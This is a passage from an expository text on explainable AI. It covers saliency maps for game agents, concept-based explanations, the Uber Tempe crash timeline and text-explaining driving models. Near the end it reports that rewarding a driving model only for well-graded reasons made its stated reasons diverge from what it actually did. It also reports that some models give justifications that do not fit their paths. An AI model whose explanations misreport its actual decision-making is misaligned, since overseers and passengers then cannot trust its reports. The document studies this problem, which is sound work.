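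S = ½ × Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²,

with the sum taken over all the moves.

Suppose the scores for up, stay and down are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 0.5 and 1.1, so S = ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Blurring an empty corner changes only the first score, to 1.9, so S = 0.005. The researchers repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs per frame, and colour the screen according to S to make a *saliency map*. In this example, the ball is bright and the corner is dark.

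Squaring removes the direction of the change. If blurring the ball had changed the scores to 3.0, 0.5 and −0.9 instead, making the agent more likely to move up, the ball would be exactly as bright.

Other methods alter the image differently. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four, including one that uses randomly generated masks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the blur, but applies it to a layer inside the network and measures how much that layer's activity changes, rather than how much the scores change. This can reveal pixels that affect the network without affecting the next move, but the units in that layer have no names either.

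### When it is enough to know where

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people who aren't experts. They trained two agents to imitate a stronger agent at Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. They added a few "hint" pixels to the top of each frame, which encoded the stronger agent's most likely move for the first agent and were random for the second. Both agents played well, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them, but the first had learned to rely on hints that aren't in the ordinary game.

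Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents, first without maps and then with them, and said each time which agent had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 chose the sound agent and 15 the one that relied on hints. With maps, 18 chose the sound agent and 8 the other. Five couldn't tell either time. Some of the improvement may come from watching the agents twice, since no comparison group watched the videos a second time without maps.

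With the maps, 21 of the 31 students said that the agent trained on real hints relied mainly on the hint pixels. For those 21, the map probably meets all four conditions, because it accurately shows what the agent relies on and they can use it to pick the better agent. They didn't need to know what the hint pixels represented to the agent. The pixels are a few dots at the edge of the screen that play no part in Breakout, so it was enough to know that the agent depended on them.

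### Stories read into the maps

Some parts of a saliency map are harder to interpret. When a strong Pong agent was about to return the ball, its map was bright on its own paddle and almost dark on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beat this particular opponent, which was fully predictable. This may be right, but they didn't test it by changing the opponent.

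In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for claims of this kind and found 46, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also tried to explain its behaviour. Researchers had supported only three of the claims with further experiments. Some would be hard to test. One was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest shot at a diver because it mistook him for an enemy, and it isn't clear what observation would count against that.

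Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state what is bright on the map, what the agent has learned to represent and how it behaves as a result. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the map changes as the claim predicts. This is a better test than blurring, which produces pictures the game would never display, so the network's output for them may mean little. They tested three claims of their own this way, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could move any object. In Breakout, a "tunnel" is a gap through the wall that lets the ball bounce around behind it. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player covers a set of passages while avoiding enemies.

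| Claim suggested by the maps | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels | They moved the wall sideways, and in some trials the ball and paddle too | The tunnel was much brighter in some positions than in others |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way | They reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down | The agent played worse, but the score stayed about as bright |
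| The Amidar agent identifies nearby enemies and so avoids them | They moved enemies nearer and further away | Brightness hardly depended on distance |

None of the three claims held up. The agent did depend on the displayed score, since it typically died earlier when the researchers altered the score. But the saliency maps gave little indication of how its play would change. Across three kinds of map, the correlation between changes in brightness and changes in reward ranged from −0.10 to 0.29.

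In ordinary play, the blur method made nearer enemies somewhat brighter, with correlations between brightness and distance from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13. Ordinary play alone would therefore have suggested a stronger link between brightness and distance than the researchers found by changing the game.

We can't infer that most of the 46 published claims are false, because Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own choosing, using one training method on two games. Their test of the tunnel claim is also rather strict. An agent that always digs on the same side may have learned to aim at tunnels there, and a shifted wall may be unfamiliar to it. Even so, "aims at tunnels" would be too general a description of what it had learned.

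The three published claims with experimental support held up, and all three concern weaknesses. For instance, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their visualisations that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. Researchers can use a map to decide what to test, as Annasamy and Sycara did, but they still have to run the test.

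### No name for the bright patch

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past a skull to reach a key. Suppose an agent jumps over the skull, the map is bright there, and a player asks why it jumped instead of walking on to the left.

The bright patch is compatible with several accounts of what the network is responding to. The network may respond to the skull as something that kills, or to any pale shape at that height, or it may use the skull as a landmark for its progress along a memorised route. These possibilities predict different behaviour if somebody moves the skull, but the map can't distinguish between them because it shows where the network was sensitive, not what it took the region to be. By contrast, the robot vacuum's designers had named its percept, so its owner could understand "Edge detected" well enough to see that it was wrong about the rug.

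An agent may also have learned something that no human description fits. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, see little reason to expect a learning system's own abstractions to match the ones people use. They also argue that people can't cope with explanations made only of images and recordings once a task becomes complicated. They leave open whether an AI system needs symbols for its own reasoning, but want it to have a vocabulary of human concepts for communicating with people, since that communication is for people's benefit.

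### Explaining in the player's words

Members of the same research group had already built such a system in *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020). They start with a list of concepts that a user considers relevant, such as "holding the key" or "skull on the left". For each concept, they collect game states in which it holds and others in which it doesn't, and use these to train a *classifier*, a small program that judges whether the concept holds in a new state.

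The user then proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, such as walking left instead of jumping. The system tries this out in the agent's model of the game, and finds that it fails at the skull. To explain the failure, it looks for a condition that walking left requires and that was missing at that point. It first lists every concept that was false there. It then samples nearby states in which walking left works, and crosses out any concept that is false in one of them, since the move evidently doesn't need it. An invented example with three concepts shows the procedure:

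| State | Does walking left work? | No skull on the left | Holding the key | On the top platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure | No | False | False | False |
| Sample 1 | Yes | True | False | True |
| Sample 2 | Yes | True | False | False |

Sample 1 rules out the key, and sample 2 rules out the platform. Only "no skull on the left" remains, so the system tells the player that walking left failed because the skull was on the left. If it had ruled out every concept, it would have reported that the list of concepts was incomplete.

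An alternative may also work but cost too much. In a modified version of the game, the player can attack the skull. The explanation is that attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

The system also calculates the probability that a move requires each remaining concept. Suppose a concept is true in a share p of all sampled states. If the move requires the concept, the concept will be true in every state where the move works. If not, it will be true in roughly a share p of those states. Assuming the classifier makes no errors, each working state in which the concept is true multiplies the odds that the move requires it by 1/p. With p = 0.5, ten such states turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. With p = 0.99, they raise the probability only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

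This matters for the skull, because "no skull on the left" is true nearly everywhere. In tests, the system found the expected condition for all four failures in Montezuma's Revenge, but its confidence was barely above 50 per cent for the three on the game's first screen. The classifiers in those tests read the console's memory instead of the screen. Tests on versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, used classifiers that worked from images. In both games, the classifiers were right more than 99 per cent of the time on average.

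Sreedharan and colleagues then asked students to compare these explanations with simpler ones. Of 20 students, 19 preferred learning which condition was missing to learning only that the move had failed. For explanations about costs, 16 of 20 preferred the version that used concepts, according to the main text, but only 14 did according to the appendix. A result of 14 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

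Students also played a version of Sokoban in which the box moves only after the player turns on a switch. Whenever a player tried a move whose condition wasn't met, the game restarted and displayed an explanation.

| Explanation after a mistake | Players | Average time to finish | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing condition, in words | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| A saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

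Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). This isn't surprising, since the words reveal the rule and the map only highlights an area that includes the switch. No group played without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the map helped a little or not at all. It also tests whether people understood the puzzle, not whether they understood an agent that plays it.

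### A translation that may lose the reason

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) say that in methods of this kind, a machine learns to translate explanations from its internal representations into an agreed vocabulary. But the sentence about the skull describes the game, and may not describe the agent's decision. In the Sokoban tests, the researchers produced the plans by playing the game themselves, so there was no agent's decision to explain.

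Whether this matters depends on the agent. If a planning program simulates walking left, finds that it ends in death, and chooses to jump, the sentence comes close to the program's actual reason. Sreedharan and colleagues have such agents in mind, since they assume the agent's way of deciding is sound for its model of the task.

A network that maps pixels to moves may have no model of the game. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, class such agents as reactive, meaning they respond to their surroundings without planning ahead. According to Sakai and Nagai, making such an agent's policy transparent reveals what it does in each state, but the only reason available for an action is that it is expected to maximise the agent's reward. If the network has memorised when to jump, as the Ms. Pac-Man agent had apparently memorised its route, the sentence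 about the skull is true of the game but does not explain why the agent jumped.

The verdicts below are for a player who wants to know why the agent jumped and what it will do next time.

| Output | Communicative effectiveness | Accuracy sufficiency | Truth sufficiency | Epistemic satisfaction | Effective explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A saliency map, bright over the skull | Fails: she can't tell what the agent would do if the skull moved | Fails: it shows where the network is sensitive, not why it jumped | Hardly applies: a coloured patch states nothing about the skull | May meet it, if she reads a story into it | No |
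| "Walking left fails when the skull is on the left", about a planner that simulated this | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it, probably | Yes, probably |
| The same sentence about a network that memorised when to jump | Fails: she can play better but can't predict the agent | Fails | Meets it | Meets it, probably | No |

The player can't tell from the sentence whether it describes the planner or the network that memorised its moves. The bank's reply about savings has the same fault, and a researcher can expose it with a similar test, by moving the skull and letting the agent play on. The sentence is probably accurate enough if the agent jumps wherever the skull is, but it is not faithful if the agent still jumps in the old place, where there is no longer a skull.

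The researcher could also replace the skull with another pale shape. If the agent jumps over that as well, "skull" is too narrow a translation. It is still accurate enough for the player as long as the game contains no other pale shapes of that size, but it would no longer be accurate enough on a screen with a harmless white vase.

The concept list can also cause errors. If the player never thought of the skull and the system sampled too few states, the system would keep any concept that happened to be true in all of them, and the player would get a false condition in familiar words. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily confirm what she already believes, which is one reason they calculate confidence. When the list turns out to be incomplete, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system could use a saliency map to show her the relevant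 part of the screen and ask her for a concept that describes it, which the map can't provide.

When a program plays better than any human, people may not have a suitable concept to offer. Kambhampati and colleagues think such a program may have to teach its users new concepts before it can explain its moves. They mention, as a first step, research on what the chess program AlphaZero has learned.

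## The 2018 Tempe crash and what the car recorded

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49. The public broadcaster KPBS (2019) reported that she was crossing the street with her bicycle away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

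The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Unlike the game-playing agents, which had no labels for the patterns they responded to, this car sorted every object into one of four named classes: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", meaning unknown. We can therefore look up how it classified Herzberg at each moment.

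### From detection to impact

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system predicted an object's path from a goal based on its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and from its *tracking history*, the places where the system had already detected it. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier history. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

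The car was in the right-hand of two lanes, and Herzberg was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
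| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

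The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it never predicted that she would walk across the road. Yet two of her positions would have been enough to predict it. She was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central reservation 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which began about 20 feet from that kerb, going by the NTSB's road measurements. Her speed was therefore roughly

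v = (20 − 10) / (5.6 − 3.9) ≈ 5.9 feet per second.

At that pace she would be 20 + 5.9 × 3.9 ≈ 43 feet from the kerb when the car arrived, which is in the car's lane, about 33 to 47 feet from the kerb. This rough estimate doesn't depend on knowing whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of the unknown object. At 1.2 seconds it predicted a bicycle in its own lane, and steering around it was no longer possible. This met Uber's definition of an emergency, because avoiding a collision would have required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the system held back its braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to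 check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

When that second ended, the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39.0 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

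Without the delay, the impact would have been slower, but the car still could not have reached full braking in time. Its deceleration could rise by at most 5 m/s³, so reaching the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By then the system had spent about four seconds predicting that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path.

Uber supplied the data for this timeline. Investigators could check the car's speeds against the Volvo's own recorders, but only Uber's system recorded the classes and predicted paths. The NTSB's documents are inconsistent about the first class. It is "other" in the text of the *Vehicle Automation Report*, but "vehicle" in that report's table and in the final report.

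### The event and the design

The timeline helps explain why this car hit Herzberg that night. Explaining why a car with this software could make such a mistake at all requires looking at its design. But the design alone doesn't explain why the crash happened when it did, since Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk.

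The most discussed part of the design is that the system did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, it could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, as long as it kept detecting her and classifying her as a pedestrian. The missing goal was therefore dangerous mainly in combination with the system's changing classifications and the loss of her tracking history.

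It is less clear why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the system's lack of any provision for people crossing away from crosswalks. In another, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but wouldn't assign them the goal of crossing there. If the second passage is right, the missing goal explains the bad predictions but not the wrong classifications. Neither the timeline nor the description of the design explains why the lidar system classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next.

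Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg walked. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed ideal sensor performance.

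After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed action suppression and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so we can't tell which would have been enough.

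### Four people who might ask why

Under Besold and Uckelman's conditions, the same log can be an effective explanation for one reader but not for another. Accuracy again concerns what the log shows about the system, and truth concerns what it shows about the world. The entry "classified as vehicle" accurately records how the system classified Herzberg, even though she wasn't a vehicle.

The operator had no log to read in the last seconds, and her tablet displayed only the route and the car's movement. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. An attentive operator needed a warning more than an explanation. A live display of the car's object classifications might have done harm,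 because 3.9 seconds before impact it would have shown a vehicle staying in the next lane, which is a reason not to brake.

An engineer who knows the rules about goals and history can see from the log that every change of class except the last came with a prediction that the object would stay still, and she can change the program so that it keeps the history. To learn why the classes changed, however, she has to examine the classifier itself.

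An investigator has to explain the whole crash, including what people did. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of automated-vehicle testing. The investigators needed video, phone records, toxicology tests and company documents to establish these findings.

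If a member of Herzberg's family asked why the car didn't stop for her, they would find in the log a list of the things it mistook her for. A better answer would be: "The car detected Elaine more than five seconds before it hit her. It kept changing its classification of her, and each time it stopped using the record of where she had been, so it didn't predict that she was crossing. Uber relied on the employee in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies, and she was looking down." This answer is accurate and true, but communicative effectiveness is a hard condition to apply to it, because the family doesn't use the car and so has no dealings with it that the answer could improve. The condition makes more sense here if it also covers helping the family decide whom to hold responsible and what changes to demand.

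| Reader and question | Communicative effectiveness | Accuracy sufficiency | Truth sufficiency | Epistemic satisfaction | Is the log an effective explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: why isn't the car braking? | Fails: she can't read it in time | Meets it | Meets it | Fails | No |
| Engineer: why did the system mispredict her path? | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it, probably | Yes, probably |
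| Investigator: why did the crash happen? | Meets it only in part | Meets it for the system, if Uber's data are right | Meets it | Fails: the human causes are missing | No, but it is important evidence |
| Family: why didn't the car stop for her? | Fails | Meets it | Meets it | Fails, probably | No |

### What the car took to be there

Uber expected its operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not because the system had misclassified something. An attentive operator could have seen a woman in the road, but not whether the car had detected her. The operator would have had to infer that from the car's behavior, which was misleading. Between 3.9 and 0.2 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph because it had planned a right turn at the next junction. Anyone who noticed this could easily have thought it was slowing for the woman.

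This is an example of the *perceptual belief problem*, the difficulty of judging what a robot's sensors lead it to believe. Thellman and Ziemke blame it for many failures of communication between people and social robots. People who share the road with a test car face the same problem, even though the car isn't a social robot. The NTSB couldn't determine whether Herzberg failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake for her. If she assumed it would brake, she was also relying on a belief about what the car had detected.

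The Tempe case is more complicated because the system's classification of the pedestrian alternated between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about one second. Someone who knew how the system classified her at 3.9 seconds would have been wrong almost immediately afterwards. The robot vacuum also made a mistake when it detected an edge, but it did so consistently, so an owner could learn that dark rugs stop it. The most useful thing for the car to report would have been the instability itself, for example "There is an object ahead that the system can't identify."

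A report of what a system perceives can also be completely faithful and still mislead, as can a proof based on an idealised model of the road. At 3.9 seconds, the system based its prediction on "vehicle in the left lane". An operator who trusted the display would have made the same mistake as the car.

### "It took her for a vehicle"

People usually explain what somebody did by citing a belief and a goal. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends such explanations for machines. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he holds that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so helps us predict it, though he doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent, which he calls the *intentional stance*. We can predict a chess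 program's moves far more easily by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by tracing its code.

Zerilli argues that an explanation citing a machine's beliefs and goals is often enough to judge whether its decision was justified, provided the explanation is brief and tracks the system's behaviour. One of his reasons is that when a machine takes over a human task, we should start from the standards we apply to people, and nobody would ask for brain scans of a council that had voted to ban tall buildings. He also argues that we can use predictions to check explanations, because the reasons someone cites were really at work only if we could use them to predict the same outcome in a replay. One of his examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" predicts the classifier's answers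 and is enough to reject them as unjustified.

The explanation "It took her for a vehicle" is brief. Suppose the car's goal was to follow its route without a collision. If it believed a vehicle was travelling along the next lane, we would expect it to drive on, and it did so at 3.9 seconds.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the belief had changed, and the system predicted a bicycle in the car's lane. An agent with that belief and that goal would brake as hard as it could, but the car did not. A defender of Zerilli could explain the next second by adding a belief that the bicycle might be a false alarm and a wish not to brake for nothing. Explaining what came after would also require a wish to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision completely. That wish restates Uber's braking rule, and nobody would have guessed it from the car's goal of avoiding collisions.

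The explanation is also misleading about the earlier seconds. A human driver who mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle would still have noticed that she was moving across the road, and would probably have slowed down. The wrong classification would have mattered much less if the system had used her earlier positions. When we take the intentional stance, we treat the car as a rational agent, and we don't expect a rational agent to forget how an object was moving whenever it reclassifies that object.

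Zerilli's theory allows for this, since he accepts that people need an explanation of the design when the belief-and-goal version doesn't predict reliably or when they want to prevent malfunctions. He also limits his argument to supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, and to the question of whether their decisions are justified. "It took her for a vehicle" may well be enough for somebody who only wants to know whether the car was right to drive on at 3.9 seconds. But an engineer given only that explanation would try to improve the classifier and might leave the rule about tracking history in place.

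The explanation "It kept changing its classification of her and losing track of her movement" is nearly as short, and it fits the car's behaviour much better until the last 1.2 seconds, when the braking rules take over. So a brief explanation in everyday words is possible, as Zerilli would expect, but only somebody who knew the design could have written it.

### Asking one component after another

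Several components, including the classifier, the path predictor and the braking rules, played different parts in the crash. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff argues that most work on explainable AI deals with single components, and proposes a way to explain whole systems. He opens with an invented crash in which an investigator asks a self-driving car why it didn't stop. The car answers that another car was close behind and that it had no alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks further about the lack of an alternative and eventually learns that the image processor hadn't recognised the pedestrian as human, because the packages he was carrying obscured him.

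In Winikoff's proposal, every component has its own recorder, or "black box", and its own explainer. The user sees a single interface, which passes each question to a suitable explainer. She can ask "Why did you do this?" or "Why did you believe this?", and can pick out part of an answer to question further. When one component relied on information from another, the answer refers to it, so that the next question can go there. Applied to Tempe, with answers from the NTSB's findings, the questions might run like this:

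| Question | Component | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't the car brake hard 1.2 seconds before impact? | Braking rules | They suppressed braking for one second in an emergency |
| Why hadn't it acted earlier? | Motion planner | Until 1.5 seconds before impact, no predicted path met the car's, and it then planned to steer round the object |
| Why did it predict that she would stay still or keep to the next lane? | Path predictor | It ignored her history after each change of class, and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane |
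| Why did it keep changing her class? | Classifier | The NTSB's account gives no answer |

This would suit the engineer and the investigator, who have time for follow-up questions. The first and third answers give rules that applied on every trip, and the second describes what happened on this one, so the design and the event would be easier to tell apart than they are in the log.

Winikoff lists several unsolved problems. If several components contributed to a decision, it may not be clear which should provide the explanation. To answer "Why didn't you brake?", a system may need a record of the alternatives it considered or a way to reconstruct them. A complete record could be very large. Users also need some assurance that an explanation is authentic, so he suggests encryption or a separate, tamper-proof recorder. Such a safeguard would have helped in Tempe, where investigators depended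 on the company they were investigating for the record of what its system had perceived.

Supplying the classifier's missing answer would take a different kind of record. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes that a robot store its raw sensor readings alongside the beliefs it formed from them and the plans those beliefs triggered. In the paper's example, a wheeled robot inspecting drums of radioactive waste is travelling from waypoint A to waypoint B when it interprets its sensor data as an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the robot can reply that its sensors indicate an obstacle on the way to B and show her an image of what it detected so that she can check.

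The image is the most useful part of this reply because it lets her notice that the "obstacle" is a shadow. From the word alone, she could learn how the robot had classified what it detected, but not whether it was right. In the Tempe case, seeing the lidar readings next to the word "vehicle" might have let an engineer recognize at once that the object was too small to be a car. The NTSB's investigators did something similar when they examined Uber's playback of the sensor data, but only after the crash.

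Luckcuck and colleagues haven't built the system. They want a program that reasons with explicit beliefs to make the main decisions, and would restrict neural networks to narrower tasks such as recognising objects in images. A network could therefore still turn a reading into the belief "vehicle". The stored pair would show that the belief was wrong, but not why the network had formed it.

They also suggest letting people question a robot about things it hasn't done. An inspector could ask why it can't go to a certain waypoint, and the robot would try out the instruction internally and report which rule prevents it. Before the crash, Uber's engineers could have used a similar method to ask how the car would respond to a person crossing Mill Avenue, where Herzberg died, away from a crosswalk. An accurate answer would have revealed the missing goal, but it would have revealed the lost tracking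 history only if the trial had also included a classifier that kept changing how it classified the person.

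## Self-driving cars that put their manoeuvres into words

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained software to explain a car's manoeuvres in sentences such as "the car slows down because the light is red". Unlike the Atari agents, such a model can explain itself in words, but its explanations may not reflect what actually controls the car, and a passenger has only seconds to use them.

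### A driver, an observer and a controller

Kim and colleagues started with 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, each about 40 seconds long. They hired online annotators who knew American driving rules and asked them to imagine being driving instructors. For each manoeuvre, the annotator typed what the driver did in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The resulting dataset, BDD-X, has over 26,000 annotated manoeuvres. Researchers still use it, for example in *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of how people word such explanations.

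The *controller* is a neural network that learns to imitate the drivers. It divides the camera picture into 240 regions, computes a list of numbers xᵢ for each, and combines them as

y = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where Σ αᵢ = 1.

From y and the car's current motion, the model predicts the acceleration and the change of course. The weights αᵢ, called its *attention*, show which regions could have influenced the prediction, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a region with a high weight may still have had no effect. The researchers could make the attention map easier to read by concentrating the weight on fewer regions, but this made the driving predictions less accurate. At one setting, the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

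A second network, the text generator, writes the sentence. It receives the controller's two predictions and its own weighted summary of the picture. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of setting those weights. With *strong alignment*, the generator uses the controller's attention. With *weak alignment*, it has its own attention αʲ but pays a penalty during training for departing from the controller's, αᶜ:

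penalty = λ × Σ αᵢᶜ (log αᵢᶜ − log αᵢʲ).

Suppose there are only two regions, and the controller puts 0.9 of its attention on a traffic light and 0.1 on a parked car. If the generator uses the same weights, the penalty is 0. If it divides its attention equally, the sum is 0.37, and if it reverses the weights, the sum is 1.76. In the third version, the generator has its own attention and pays no penalty.

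Kim and colleagues call the sentences from the first two versions *introspective explanations*, because they draw on the controller's internal state, and those from the third *rationalisations*, which justify the behaviour after the fact. In one example, the controller's attention was on a slow car in front. The introspective explanations mentioned that car, and the rationalisation was "because it's turning to the right". Kim and colleagues say both kinds might help people accept self-driving cars, but a rationalisation is less useful to someone who wants to understand what causes the car's behaviour.

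They then had three judges rate sentences for 250 stretches of video, and counted a sentence as correct if at least two judges did.

| Version | "Because" part correct | Description of the manoeuvre correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 66.0% | 93.5% |

The best version beat the rationalisations by five stretches of video out of 250, which could easily be chance. Even a larger gap wouldn't have shown that the sentences reflected how the controller worked, because the judges could compare a sentence with the road but not with the controller, so they rated how plausible it was. Kim and colleagues likewise describe the gain from alignment as an improvement in plausibility "from a human perspective".

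An observer guessed why a human driver slowed down, and the same kind of sentence is now attached to the prediction of a controller trained to imitate the driver. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations are rationalisations, and that nobody can obtain a controller's true reasons to use as training data. Strong alignment ensures only that the sentence and the prediction draw on the same part of the image. If the traffic light and the brake lamps of the car ahead are in one region, the controller may respond to the lamps while the generator writes about the traffic light. The same uncertainty applies to the bright patch over the skull in Montezuma's Revenge.

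The sentence also can't have influenced the driving, because Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and kept it fixed while they trained the generator. That alone doesn't rule it out as an explanation. MYCIN's printed trace didn't cause the program's conclusions either, but it was a record of how the program had reached them.

### Reasons written before the path

In newer systems, a *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images, writes text about them and then outputs a path for the car. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained one. This model receives images and the car's recent motion, writes its reasons, and then uses all three to compute a path for about the next six seconds.

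Human annotators and GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote the reasons it learned from. The annotators first watched two seconds of a recording and noted whatever might affect the next decision. They then watched the following six seconds, picked the decision from a fixed list (such as yielding or a "nudge" to one side within the lane) and wrote a sentence linking it to what they had noted. This order keeps them from citing something nobody could have observed yet, such as a pedestrian who steps out later. GPT-5 followed a similar procedure for most of the data. As in BDD-X, the results are an observer's reasons for what a recorded car did.

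NVIDIA's researchers first taught the model to output paths, then to imitate the labelled reasons and paths together. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward. One was for reasons close to the label, as graded by another AI model on a scale from 0 to 5. Another was for a smooth, safe path close to the recorded one.

The third was for agreement between text and path. To score it, a program converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", works out from the text what the car is supposed to do, and compares the two. The score is 1 if they match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text. The averages below are for a small version of the model.

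| Training | Grade for reasons (0–5) | Agreement of text and path | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus rewards for reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When the researchers rewarded the model only for its reasons, the reasons improved, but the car did what the text said less often. Someone who read the text without watching the car would have preferred this second model to the first.

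Accurate driving doesn't guarantee that a model's words match its driving either. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give justifications that didn't fit those paths. Training for consistency made the paths about 5 per cent less accurate, whereas NVIDIA's became more accurate, so it isn't clear whether improving consistency has to reduce accuracy.

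### Agreement without dependence

Suppose one program brakes at red lights, and a second, unconnected program captions the same video "slowing because the light is red". The caption would always match the braking but have no effect on it. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some driving models come close to this. They compute the text and the path from shared visual features, and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. One motive for the design is that writing out long reasons takes too long on the road.

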